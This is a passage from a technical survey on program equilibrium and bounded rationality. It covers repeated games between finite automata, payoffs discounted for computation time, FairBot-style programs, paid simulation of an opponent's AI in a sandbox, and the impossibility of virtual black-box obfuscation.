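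Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, including Self-AIXI, can permanently fail to reach a best response to their own beliefs. Catt and colleagues had conjectured that this would not happen for any reasonable set of hypotheses.

### Approximating the oracle

No program can act as a reflective oracle, because Liar could use that program to predict its own output and then do the opposite. The usual reply is that limit computability at least makes approximation possible. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical. They suggest that it could lead to practical methods, but don't test any.

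Their procedure would be very slow. At stage 10, each of ten queries can have any of 1,025 probabilities, which gives about 10^30 possible tables. Also, no program can calculate when to stop and rely on the current answer, because a contrarian program could make the same calculation, read the answer about itself and do the opposite.

Small cases are much easier. Fallenstein and colleagues show that if finitely many programs ask only about each other, and each asks a limited number of questions, the oracle's answers correspond to a Nash equilibrium of a finite game. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore supply the answers. With n queries and at most B questions per program, the game has n(2B + 1) players. Matching pennies, with two queries and helpers that each ask two questions, gives a game with ten players.

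It would be simpler to solve matching pennies directly. More generally, players who know the game could all use the same algorithm to find one of its equilibria, and each play their part of it. For that game, the algorithm would serve the same purpose as a shared reflective oracle, but the players would still have to agree on which algorithm to use.

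## Repeated games between finite automata

Another way to make opponents predictable is to limit their memory. In 1981, the game theorist Robert Aumann suggested modelling players in repeated games as finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each player chooses a machine, which receives the other machine's moves as input but not its code. Two such machines eventually repeat the same sequence of moves, so anyone who has both can work out the whole game in advance. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain if players prefer smaller machines, but a cap on size can make it possible in games where unlimited players would always defect.

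### Players with a fixed number of states

A finite automaton for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has a set of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has a move, C or D, and a rule that gives the next state for each move the opponent might make. Two well-known strategies need two states each:

| Machine | State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
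|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperating (start) | C | Cooperating | Punishing |
| | Punishing | D | Cooperating | Punishing |
| Grim trigger | Cooperating (start) | C | Cooperating | Punishing |
| | Punishing | D | Punishing | Punishing |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects forever. CooperateBot and DefectBot need only one state.

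Economists often measure a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can play it. As Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, this automaton has one state for each different way the strategy might continue after some history. Some simple strategies have infinitely many continuations, so no finite automaton can play them. One example is to defect exactly when the opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated. This requires tracking the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit.

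Two machines with 10 and 20 states have only 200 combinations of states, so their play starts repeating by round 201. Many questions that Rice's theorem makes undecidable for general programs are also easy to answer for finite automata. For example, following two machines through every pair of states they can reach together shows whether they always make the same moves. A CliqueBot for automata could use this test to ignore differences in how the machines are written.

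### Finding a best response

Suppose a player knows the opponent's machine and wants the highest long-run average payoff. Against tit-for-tat, the player has these options:

| Tit-for-tat's state | Player's move | Player's payoff | Tit-for-tat's next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | C | 2 | Cooperating |
| Cooperating | D | 3 | Punishing |
| Punishing | C | 0 | Cooperating |
| Punishing | D | 1 | Punishing |

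The average payoff depends only on the loop the player ends up in. Keeping tit-for-tat in its cooperating state earns 2, alternating between its two states earns 1.5, and keeping it in its punishing state earns 1. Always cooperating is therefore a best response, and CooperateBot can do it with one state.

The same method works for any machine. At least one best loop visits each of the opponent's states at most once, and the shortest route to that loop doesn't repeat any states either. A machine can follow the route and then the loop with one state for each opponent state it visits, so a player never needs more states than the opponent has. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) builds its theory on this fact.

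Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that a program can find a best response in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is hard if the number can grow. The player has to track the combined states of all the opponents, and 20 opponents with three states each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

Uncertainty about a single opponent causes a similar difficulty. Suppose the opponent is either CooperateBot or grim trigger. Defecting once would reveal which it is, but would also make grim trigger defect forever. Always defecting earns 3 against CooperateBot and 1 against grim trigger, while always cooperating earns 2 against both, so defecting is worth the risk only if CooperateBot is more likely. With many possible machines, the player has to plan for all of them at once. Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity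 of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that it is then hard to find a best response, or even to check whether a given machine is one. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time if the number of possible machines is known in advance.

### Why players drop unused punishments

If players don't care about the size of their machines, two grim triggers are in equilibrium and earn 2 each, because a player who defects loses the other's cooperation forever. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, considered players who first maximise their average payoff and then, among machines that earn the same, prefer the one with the fewest states. A pair of machines is a "solution" if neither player would want to replace its machine at any point in the game.

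Two grim triggers are not a solution. Neither ever enters its punishing state, so a player can remove that state and earn the same payoff with a smaller machine. But what remains is CooperateBot, which the other player can exploit. A similar argument rules out any pair of machines that ends in constant mutual cooperation:

1. Suppose that both machines cooperate in every round from some point on. Each player earns 2.
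2. If either machine has more than one state, its player could now replace it with CooperateBot. The moves and the payoff would stay the same, and the player would have fewer states.
3. So both machines would have to be CooperateBot already.
4. Either player could then switch to DefectBot, which also has one state, and earn 3.

Rubinstein compares this to institutions and skills that decay when people don't use them regularly.

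The preference for small machines also forces the players to change moves at the same time. Suppose the first player cooperates and then defects, while the second cooperates in both rounds. If the second player uses a separate state for each round, the extra state only counts rounds. The second player could save that state by staying in one state until the first player changes its move. In a solution, the repeating part of the game therefore contains either only matching moves or only opposite moves. Rubinstein also shows that it can't mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

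Apart from permanent defection, this leaves only arrangements in which the players take turns exploiting each other. Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, describes a two-state machine that does this. In its Give state it cooperates, then moves to Take whatever the opponent did. In its Take state it defects until the opponent cooperates, then moves to Give. If one player starts in Give and the other in Take, each alternately earns 3 and 0, averaging 1.5 per round. A player who refuses to give gets stuck in mutual defection and earns 1 per round. Punishing this refusal requires no extra memory, because each machine needs its Take state anyway.

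### Which payoffs survive

Rubinstein and Abreu studied ordinary Nash equilibria, in which players compare machines only at the start of the game. Mutual cooperation is then possible if the machines begin by using their punishments. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, call such a machine a "password machine". With the payoffs used here, it needs three states. It defects twice and then cooperates as long as the opponent does the same, and any departure from this pattern sends it back to the beginning.

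Two of these machines defect for two rounds and then cooperate forever, so they earn 2 on average. Against one of them, DefectBot gets repeating payoffs of 1, 1 and 3, which average 5/3. A two-state machine can't earn more than this, because it can't defect twice and then cooperate when the opponent has defected throughout. So neither player can use fewer states without earning less. If the machines defected for only one round, DefectBot would average (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as a cooperator, with fewer states. The three-state machines are not a solution in Rubinstein's stricter sense, because after the second round both players would want to drop the states they had finished using.

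In general, Rubinstein and Abreu found that the equilibrium payoffs lie on two lines that form a cross on a graph. For the payoffs used here, one line runs from (1, 1) to (2, 2) and the other from (1, 2) to (2, 1). If the players didn't try to save memory, many other payoffs would be possible. For example, the first player could defect in every fourth round while the second always cooperated, giving them averages of 2.25 and 1.5. Threats of permanent defection could sustain this arrangement, but its payoffs aren't on either line, because one player changes moves while the other doesn't.

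Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, show that this result depends on two assumptions: that each player chooses a machine without randomizing, and that players would add any number of states for the smallest increase in payoff. If players can choose machines at random and each state slightly reduces a player's payoff, every payoff pair that gives both players more than 1 is again an equilibrium payoff in the limit as that reduction shrinks to zero. In their construction, each machine reuses some of its states to save memory, and the opponent can depart from the plan without punishment while the machine is in those states. But the opponent doesn't know which states these are, and finding them takes a much larger machine, whose extra states would reduce the opponent's payoff by more than the departure would add.

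Muhammad and Joseph can calculate how large a fixed penalty per state must be to rule out mutual cooperation in a Nash equilibrium with definite machines. Their formula gives a limit of 1/6 per state per round here. At that penalty, the three-state machine earns 2 − 3/6 = 1.5, and DefectBot earns 5/3 − 1/6 = 1.5 against it. Taking turns can survive a higher penalty. Its two-state machine earns 1.5 minus the penalty for two states, while DefectBot earns 1 minus the penalty for one, so switching to DefectBot raises a player's payoff only when the penalty exceeds 1/2 per state.

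### When the players know which round is last

Suppose instead that the players know the game will last exactly 100 rounds. In round 100 nobody can punish a defection, so both players defect. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, shows that players without computational limits defect throughout and each earn 1 per round.

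A player with too few states can't follow this reasoning because it can't count to the last round. The lecture slides *Rationality and Complexity* show that two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium if every machine must have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. In a 100-round game, the only way to do better against tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which gains one unit. Tit-for-tat cooperates in all 100 rounds, so its moves don't signal when the end is near, and the other machine needs 100 states to count to the last round. Defecting one round earlier gains nothing, because the last two rounds then yield 3 + 1 instead of 2 + 2.

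Larger machines could count the rounds, but Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that they may still cooperate. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines are limited to between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player within 1/k of the payoff for mutual cooperation. With k = 10, for example, both players earn at least 1.9 per round in such an equilibrium, even if their machines have up to T^10 states.

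The trick is to make the players use up their memory on something else. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis (1994) did this with what the lecture slides call "business cards":

1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a sequence of d moves, its business card.
2. In the next d rounds, the players even out any difference in their scores.
3. They then cooperate for a long stretch, after which each plays a sequence that depends on both cards. They repeat this step until the game ends.
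4. If either player makes a wrong move, the other defects forever.

A card of 20 moves has about a million possible versions, and a machine needs separate states for each version it might have to remember. Counting the rounds as well would require many more states for each card. The designers can choose the length of the cards so that no machine within the limit has enough states to remember the card and also count the rounds.

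Papadimitriou and Yannakakis's version allows much larger machines than Neyman's original bounds. Cooperation remains possible as long as the smaller of the two size limits is subexponential, meaning that it grows more slowly than 2^(cT) for every positive c. In a game of T rounds, a player may have to respond to any of 2^T − 1 histories of the opponent's moves, counting the empty one. A machine with that many states can therefore play any strategy in the game. If both players can use such machines, backward induction applies again and leads to constant defection. For 100 rounds, each machine would need about 10^30 states.

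*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this kind of cooperation is fragile because it relies on patterns complicated enough to use up the machines' states. If a player misread one move of a business card, it would later play the wrong sequence and start a permanent punishment. Tit-for-tat in the 100-round game doesn't have this problem, but it works only if the machines are too small to count to 100.

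### What a larger machine gains

*Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1993) tests whether a player with more memory can predict a player with less in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose two players repeatedly play matching pennies, and Matcher's machine can have up to 1,000 states while Mismatcher's can have up to a million. If Mismatcher knew which machine Matcher had chosen, it could win every round with only 1,000 states.

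Matcher's defence is to toss a coin 1,000 times before the game and build a machine that plays the results in order, over and over. The argument that this works goes as follows:

1. When a new cycle of 1,000 rounds begins, Mismatcher's machine is in one of its million states. That state determines how it will respond to the rest of the cycle.
2. For any one of these states, the chance that the machine wins at least 60% of 1,000 random rounds is less than 1 in 400 million.
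3. The chance that any of the million states does this well is therefore less than 1 in 400. If none does, Mismatcher never wins 60% of a full cycle, however long the game lasts.

If Matcher's machine has n states and Mismatcher's has at most a polynomial number, such as n² or n³, Mismatcher's advantage shrinks to zero as both machines grow. Mismatcher can win almost every round only if its machine is exponentially larger. With two moves per player, about 2.1^n states are enough in the long run, because a machine that size can try enough guesses about Matcher's cycle to find one that works. Ben-Porath's result applies to players who have to learn about each other from moves, since a player who could read the opponent's machine would need no extra memory.

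### Limited recall and short programs

Another way to limit memory is to let players recall only the last k rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round has four possible outcomes, so a player who recalls ten rounds needs at most 4^10 states, or about a million. But a player with limited recall can't imitate every finite automaton. For example, an automaton with 51 states can cooperate for 50 rounds and then defect. A player who recalls only ten rounds can't do this against an opponent who keeps cooperating, because from the tenth round of mutual cooperation on, its memory is the same every round.

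Levínský, Neyman and Zelený show in *Should I Remember More Than You?* that if an opponent recalls only the last k rounds, some best response also needs only the last k rounds. Likewise, if the opponent is an automaton with k states, some best response needs only k states. Both results hold even if the opponent chooses its moves at random, as long as its old memory and the latest moves determine its new memory.

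Recent work applies the same idea to AI agents. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* notes that many practical agents use only a limited window of recent interaction, so their future behaviour depends on which of finitely many possible memories they hold. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) turns repeated games with limited recall into games with finitely many states to study whether pricing or production algorithms learn to collude. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) notes that any Turing machine with a fixed amount of memory is equivalent to a finite automaton.

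But a short program can have an enormous number of states. A counter with 100 bits of memory has 2^100 states, so a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can still be impractically slow. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* (Chen, Tang and Wang, 2017) studies opponents with N bits of memory and a compact rule for updating them. It proves that computing how much a player can earn against such an opponent is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time, and PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones.

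They also found that a best response can need much more space than the opponent's program, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is consistent with the result that a best response never needs more states than the opponent, because a best response with no more states may still follow a sequence of moves too irregular for any short program to produce.

Limits on computation can also create equilibria in the infinitely repeated game. One of Chen and colleagues' strategies lets the opponent choose in the first round between accepting an easy arrangement with a modest payoff and earning more by passing a series of tests like Examiner's. A player with enough computing time to pass the tests would choose them, so the easy arrangement is an equilibrium only among players without that much time.

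### What the number of states leaves out

Rubinstein calls the number of states a fairly naive measure of complexity. It leaves out how complicated the rules for moving between states are, and including them can change the results. Muhammad and Joseph report that when Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram included those rules in the measure in 1990, the players defected in every round. The number of states also doesn't measure how much computation each move takes, which matters in games where running time reduces a player's payoff.

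The most important omission is the work of designing the machine. Rubinstein's model penalizes players for keeping states but not for working out which machine to use, and the 1986 paper explicitly sets that work aside. There are about 10^23 ways to fill in the table for a ten-state machine in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In equilibrium, each player must have found one of the best, and in the models with random choices, the players must also get the probabilities right. Gilboa's method makes this manageable when a player has one opponent and knows its machine, but Ben-Porath's 1990 result shows that it can be hard when the player doesn't know the machine. A player in these models may therefore be unable to count to 100 during the game but able to solve a very difficult design problem before it starts.

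## Games in which players pay for computation

In Rubinstein's model, each state in a player's machine lowers that player's payoff, but the machine's running time does not. Running time matters more in program games, because simulating an opponent or searching for a proof can take far more computation than the result is worth. If running time lowers payoffs, players have a reason to write programs that halt, so they can safely use any programming language, but they also have a reason to stop checking each other's code.

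### Payoffs that shrink with running time

In a 2008 blog post, *Discounted Time*, Fortnow first proposed reducing the value of an answer a little with every step of computation, as economists do with income that arrives later. Computer scientists usually treat a time limit as all or nothing. With a one-hour limit, an answer after an hour counts as a success and an answer after 61 minutes as a failure.

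In Fortnow's version of the program game, a player whose program takes t steps receives its normal payoff multiplied by δ^t, where δ is slightly below 1. Only the player's own steps count. Fortnow suggests 1 − 10^−12 as a realistic value of δ. At that rate, a player with a normal payoff of 2 receives 1.998 if its program takes a billion steps and about 0.74 if its program takes a trillion.

Fortnow's discount changes what counts as good play in hard games. In chess, the usual theory recommends perfect play, which nobody knows how to compute quickly. Suppose a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. With the discount, a certain win that takes more than about 4.6 trillion steps to find is worth less than immediate resignation. Fortnow expects players to search a few moves ahead and then roughly evaluate the position, much as people and chess programs do.

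### Which payoffs the players can reach

Tennenholtz's theorem is an example of a "folk theorem", a result showing that a wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. Fortnow proved another for programs that pay for time. Each player includes a random key in its program and then submits something like this:

```
def Program1(opponent_source):
    if matches_except_key(opponent_source, Program2.source):
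        return agreed_move(my_key, opponent_key)
    move = run(opponent_source, Program1.source)
    return worst_reply(move)
```

If the opponent has submitted the expected program, the two keys together determine both players' moves. Otherwise, `Program1` runs the opponent's program to find its move, then chooses the reply that gives the opponent the lowest payoff. If the opponent's program also runs `Program1`, the two simulate each other forever and both players earn 0, which punishes the player who departed from the agreement.

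The keys let the players coordinate. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, each key can be a random bit, and the players choose *a* if the bits are equal and *b* if they differ. They then always make the same choice, and each earns 1.5 on average. Neither player can change the odds by choosing its own bit, because the other bit is random. In Tennenholtz's model, each program randomises separately, so the players can't both average 1.5.

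Fortnow's punishment is also harsher than Tennenholtz's. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, Tennenholtz's programs can't push a player's average score below 1/2, because that player's program can toss a coin as it runs. Fortnow requires programs to be deterministic, although players may pick a program at random. `Program1` can therefore predict the opponent's move and win every time. This threat can sustain an agreement in which Matcher wins about 90% of the time.

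| | Tennenholtz (2004) | Fortnow (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | No loops, may randomise | Any language, deterministic |
| Running time | Free | Reduces the player's payoff |
| Coordinated random moves | No | Yes |
| Harshest punishment in matching pennies | An average of 1/2 | 0 |
| Payoffs in equilibrium | Exactly the agreed ones | As close as desired if δ is close enough to 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is an exception, since the two theorems cover essentially the same payoffs. A player's average payoff is always 1 minus the probability that it cooperates plus twice the probability that the opponent cooperates, so coordination doesn't affect it. The harshest punishment gives a player 1 in both models.

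Fortnow's theorem requires that each player be able to earn more than its punishment payoff. This game shows why:

| | Second player: L | Second player: R |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: U** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **First player: D** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

If computation doesn't reduce payoffs, the players can agree that the second plays R while the first plays U two thirds of the time. The first player then averages 1 and the second averages 3. The second player would prefer to switch to L, but the first player checks the second's code and would respond to a switch with D. When computation does reduce payoffs, the first player has no reason to check, because it can never earn more than 1 and earns exactly 1 by playing U immediately. The second player is then free to choose L. Fortnow concludes that no program equilibrium in this case has payoffs close to 1 and 3.

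### Alice's number and Bob's factors

*Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) uses the same kind of discount to explain a puzzle about factoring. Alice sends Bob a whole number, and Bob tries to find its prime factors. The winner earns 2 and the loser 1. According to ordinary game theory, Bob always wins because he can eventually factor any number. In practice, one would expect Alice to win by choosing a very large number. Neither player reads the other's code in this game.

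Each step costs Alice a small fraction ε of her payoff and costs Bob ε^r, where r is a constant above 1. Bob's computer is therefore faster or Bob is more patient. Fortnow and Santhanam look for pairs of programs that remain in equilibrium as computation gets cheaper and ε approaches 0. The result depends on how hard factoring is:

- Suppose that, however Alice generates numbers in linear time, some randomised polynomial-time method factors almost all of them. Then for large enough r, Bob wins in every equilibrium.
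- Suppose instead that Alice can generate numbers in linear time so that every randomised polynomial-time method's success rate falls to zero as the numbers get longer. Then for every r above 1, there is an equilibrium in which Alice wins.

Fortnow and Santhanam summarise this as "if and only if", but some cases fall under neither condition, such as numbers that the best fast method factors half the time.

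In the equilibrium that Alice wins, she sends a random number with about 1/(ε log(1/ε)) binary digits, and Bob gives up at once. If ε is one in a million and r is 2, the number has about 50,000 binary digits. Bob earns 1 by giving up, so factoring the number is worthwhile only if it takes fewer than about 690 billion steps. Published methods need far more steps than that for most numbers of this size.

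Even if factoring is hard, there is another equilibrium in which Bob wins. Bob submits a program that factors any number by brute force, however long it takes, and Alice sends the number 2. If Alice sent a huge number instead, Bob's program would ruin his payoff, but Alice would still lose. Fortnow and Santhanam consider Alice's equilibrium more natural because she moves first.

If the game penalizes only running time, Bob could submit a program that contains a table of the factors of every number Alice might send and quickly looks up the answer instead of computing it. The table would be exponentially large in 1/ε. Fortnow and Santhanam rule this out by requiring one fixed program to work as ε shrinks, or by limiting the program's size.

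### Naming the largest integer

In another game, each player names a whole number, and whoever names the larger number wins 100. If the numbers are equal, each player receives 50. This game has no equilibrium in ordinary game theory, not even an approximate one, because a player can always do better by naming a larger number.

If the prize is discounted for time spent computing and players can't read each other's code, both players' payoffs approach 0 in every equilibrium of the kind Fortnow and Santhanam study. The players spend so long producing enormous numbers that the discount reduces the prize to almost nothing. If one player's computer is sufficiently faster than the other's, that player wins in some equilibria.

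Reading the opponent's code prevents this waste. In Fortnow's equilibrium, each program checks that the other is the expected one and then names 1. If the other program is different, it runs that program and names a number one larger than the result. A player who submits a different program therefore earns nothing, and two players who submit the expected one earn almost 50 each.

### Charging for randomness and memory

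In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let the charge for computation depend on any feature of a machine and its run, such as its time, memory or use of random numbers. They show that such charges can leave a game with no equilibrium.

Their example is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A machine that makes a definite move costs 1, and a machine that randomises costs 2. The argument takes two steps:

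1. Against any opponent, some definite move earns at least as much as any random mixture, and it costs 1 less. So neither player randomises in equilibrium.
2. If both players make definite moves, at least one of them isn't winning. That player could switch to the move that beats the other's.

The argument works for any positive difference in cost. Charging only for time can also rule out an exact equilibrium. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free, and machines randomise by tossing fair coins. T tosses have 2^T equally likely results, and 2^T is not divisible by 3, so a machine that must stop by a fixed time can't choose each of the three moves with probability exactly 1/3. Its opponent can exploit the difference. Halpern and Pass point out that a machine can come extremely close, so an approximate equilibrium still exists. They also prove that an exact equilibrium exists if randomising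 is free, players randomise over a finite set of deterministic machines, and the game is finite and computable.

Charging players for memory can help them cooperate. Halpern and Pass consider a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation, −3 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. As with finite automata, a player can do better against tit-for-tat only by counting the rounds and defecting in the last one, which gains 2. Tit-for-tat itself needs no memory in this model, because it receives the opponent's last move as input. If each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, a memory charge of about 0.00005 is enough to make tit-for-tat the best reply to itself in a 100-round game.

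### What a charge does to FairBot

Charging players for memory can support cooperation because cheating takes memory. But in the one-shot program game, defecting takes almost no computation, while guarding against defectors may take a lot. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer noted in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) that, apart from Fortnow's work, research on program equilibrium treats access to the other player's code as free.

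A simple calculation shows what happens to FairBot_k if it isn't. Suppose that each proof search costs the player c, that CooperateBot and DefectBot cost nothing to run, and that k is large enough for FairBot_k to cooperate with itself. The payoffs are then as follows, with the row program's payoff first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 − c |
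| **DefectBot** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 − c |
| **FairBot_k** | 2 − c, 2 | 1 − c, 1 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

Two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium, however small c is. Each earns 2 − c, and either player could earn 2 by switching to CooperateBot, because the other FairBot would still find a proof and cooperate. The player who still has FairBot_k could then earn 3 by switching to DefectBot. The other player's best reply is also DefectBot, so both earn 1. Two DefectBots are the only equilibrium in the table.

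Two CliqueBots do better. If comparing texts reduces a player's payoff by m, each earns 2 − m. A player who switches, even to a program with no computation charge, earns at most 1, so the CliqueBots stay in equilibrium as long as m is less than 1. With Fortnow's suggested discount, they could spend about 690 billion steps comparing texts before the equilibrium failed. FairBot_k's search takes far more steps. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are more than 10^13 texts of up to ten symbols. Checking them all, at one step each, would reduce a payoff of 2 to less than 0.0001.

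CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so an opponent that drops the source-code comparison to save computation loses CliqueBot's cooperation. FairBot_k's decision depends only on its opponent's behaviour, so it also cooperates with opponents that cooperate without checking anything.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, but this does not solve the problem, because its opponent only has to cooperate with PrudentBot and defect against DefectBot. A program could pass both checks with almost no computation by choosing its move from one symbol where the texts of those two programs differ. PrudentBot's player could then exploit it by instead submitting a version of DefectBot with PrudentBot's symbol in that position.

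Players can preserve some cooperation by choosing programs at random. If c is below 1/2, suppose each player submits DefectBot with probability c, CooperateBot with probability 1/2 − c, and FairBot_k with probability 1/2. All three programs then earn 2 − 2c on average, so nobody gains by switching among them. With c = 0.1, each player averages 1.8. But the charge for computation again favours text matching, because a player could gain by switching to a fourth program that cooperates only with FairBot_k's exact text. FairBot_k can easily prove that this program will cooperate, so the program would average 2.3, minus the cost of comparing texts.

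### Whether players would stop checking

Fortnow's theorem fits this pattern because its programs rely on recognising each other's text. Critch observes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that these programs are about as fragile as others that compare texts.

Economists have found a similar problem in games where a leader moves first and a follower can pay to see the move. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games of this type, even a small charge leads to the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the move at all. A follower who already expects the leader to keep a commitment has no reason to pay to check it, so the leader has no reason to keep it.

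A charge for computation could gradually eliminate programs that check their opponents from a population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations without such a charge, and most ended up with a mixture of FairBot_k, CooperateBot and a program that tests how its opponent treats CooperateBot. All three earn 2 against each other, so none displaces the others. With a charge, the two programs that check would earn less than CooperateBot and become rarer. This would eventually allow defectors to invade, since in the cost-free game every fully cooperative equilibrium among the eight programs they studied gives FairBot_k a probability of at least 1/9. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* describes a similar cycle in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to constant cooperation, and back to defection.

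Small imperfections can make checking worthwhile again. Suppose a player who means to submit FairBot_k submits DefectBot by mistake with probability x. Against such a player, FairBot_k earns 1 more than CooperateBot whenever the mistake occurs, so it is the better choice if x > c. If c is 0.01, a 2% error rate is enough. Morgan and Vardy also find that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational.

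A player who abandons FairBot_k gains at most c, because no program earns more than 2 against it. Halpern and Pass argue that players will often ignore gains this small because finding and adopting a new strategy takes effort. If that effort lowers a player's payoff by more than c, two FairBots are in equilibrium after all.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what happens when only one player can look, and looking is optional. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage it. The company has already instructed the AI either to cooperate or to steal the money. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows (Alice's first):

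| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Alice walks out in every equilibrium. Now suppose that for $7,000 she can run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do. She can't do this every time in equilibrium, because the company would then always cooperate and Alice would save the money by trusting it blindly. Instead, both sides randomise:

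- The company defects with probability 7/100. Simulating then saves Alice 0.07 × 100 = 7 on average, exactly what it costs.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts the AI blindly with probability 1/6. If the company defects, it earns 150 × 1/6 = 25 on average, the same as if it cooperates.

Alice averages $16,250 and the company $25,000, so both do better than if she walks out. But there is still an equilibrium in which she walks out without simulating. If simulation becomes cheaper, the company defects less often, while Alice doesn't simulate any more often.

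Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, there is an equilibrium that is better for both players when simulating the opponent lowers a player's payoff only slightly. The Prisoner's Dilemma isn't in this class because, in their model, a player who simulates always makes the best reply to the move it sees, which in that game is always to defect.

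They also assume that the AI can't tell whether it is in a sandbox, and that simulation reveals its exact move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops the second assumption and lets Alice learn only the probability that the AI will cooperate. Each side earns 20 if the AI cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses 100 and the other side earns 100. An AI that always cooperates isn't stable, because its owner can lower the probability to 99% and Alice will still trust it. The owner can keep lowering it to about 83%, where trusting the AI earns Alice nothing on average. She then can't recover the cost of simulating, so she walks out.

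Giving Alice the option of trusting the AI with less can solve this problem. Suppose that under partial trust, both sides earn 10 if the AI cooperates, and Alice loses only 25 if it defects. If the AI's probability of cooperating falls below about 88%, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worse for the AI's owner. The owner therefore has a reason to stop lowering the probability at 88%, and if simulation takes little enough computation, both sides can profit.

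Cheap simulation can also harm both players. In another example from the 2023 paper, two people can start a business together and earn 100 each. One of them then protects their share with a random four-letter password. The other could steal the money by guessing the password, but doesn't try because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to prison. If the other can cheaply simulate the choice of password, theft becomes easy. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use. A simulation that revealed only probabilities would be harmless here, because it would show that every password was equally likely.

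## Obfuscated programs and what source code reveals

A player can have an opponent's full source code and still learn very little from it. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its code reveals as little as possible. The player can still run the obfuscated program, which may be enough to find out its move in one match but is usually not enough to find a rare exception hidden among its responses to other inputs.

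### Virtual black boxes

The most ambitious kind of obfuscation would turn a program into a "virtual black box". Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, define this by three conditions:

1. The obfuscated program gives the same output as the original on every input.
2. It is at most polynomially longer and slower.
3. If a polynomial-time method can answer some yes-or-no question from the obfuscated code, another can answer it almost as reliably just by running the program on inputs of its choice.

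Someone who had discovered a fast way to factor numbers could then sell software that used the method without giving it away. But Barak and colleagues proved, in work first published in 2001, that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses a program with two parts, which share two long random secrets, `key` and `reply`:

```
def TwoPart(part, x):
    if part == 1:
        if x == key:
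            return reply
        return 0
    if part == 2:
        if run(x, key) == reply:
            return 1
        return 0
```

Part 2 takes another program as input and tests whether that program, like part 1, turns `key` into `reply`. A decoy program for comparison has the same part 2 as `TwoPart`, but its part 1 always returns 0.

1. Anyone who has the code can give part 1 to part 2 as its input. The result is 1 for `TwoPart` and 0 for the decoy. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because scrambled code still runs.
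2. Anyone who can only run the program has to guess a secret to get anything but 0. If each secret has 100 random bits, a trillion guesses succeed with a probability of about 1 in 10^18, so the two programs look the same.
3. The code therefore answers a question that running the program doesn't, which breaks the third condition.

The proof is harder for circuits, which are programs without loops that accept a fixed number of input bits, because an obfuscated part 1 may be too long for part 2 to take as input. Barak and colleagues solve this with a part 2 that calculates with encrypted values, so a reader can work through part 1 one step at a time without learning the secrets.

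An obfuscator with unlimited time would fail too. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that their example is contrived, so the proof leaves open whether some useful programs can be virtual black boxes.

### Does having the code ever help?

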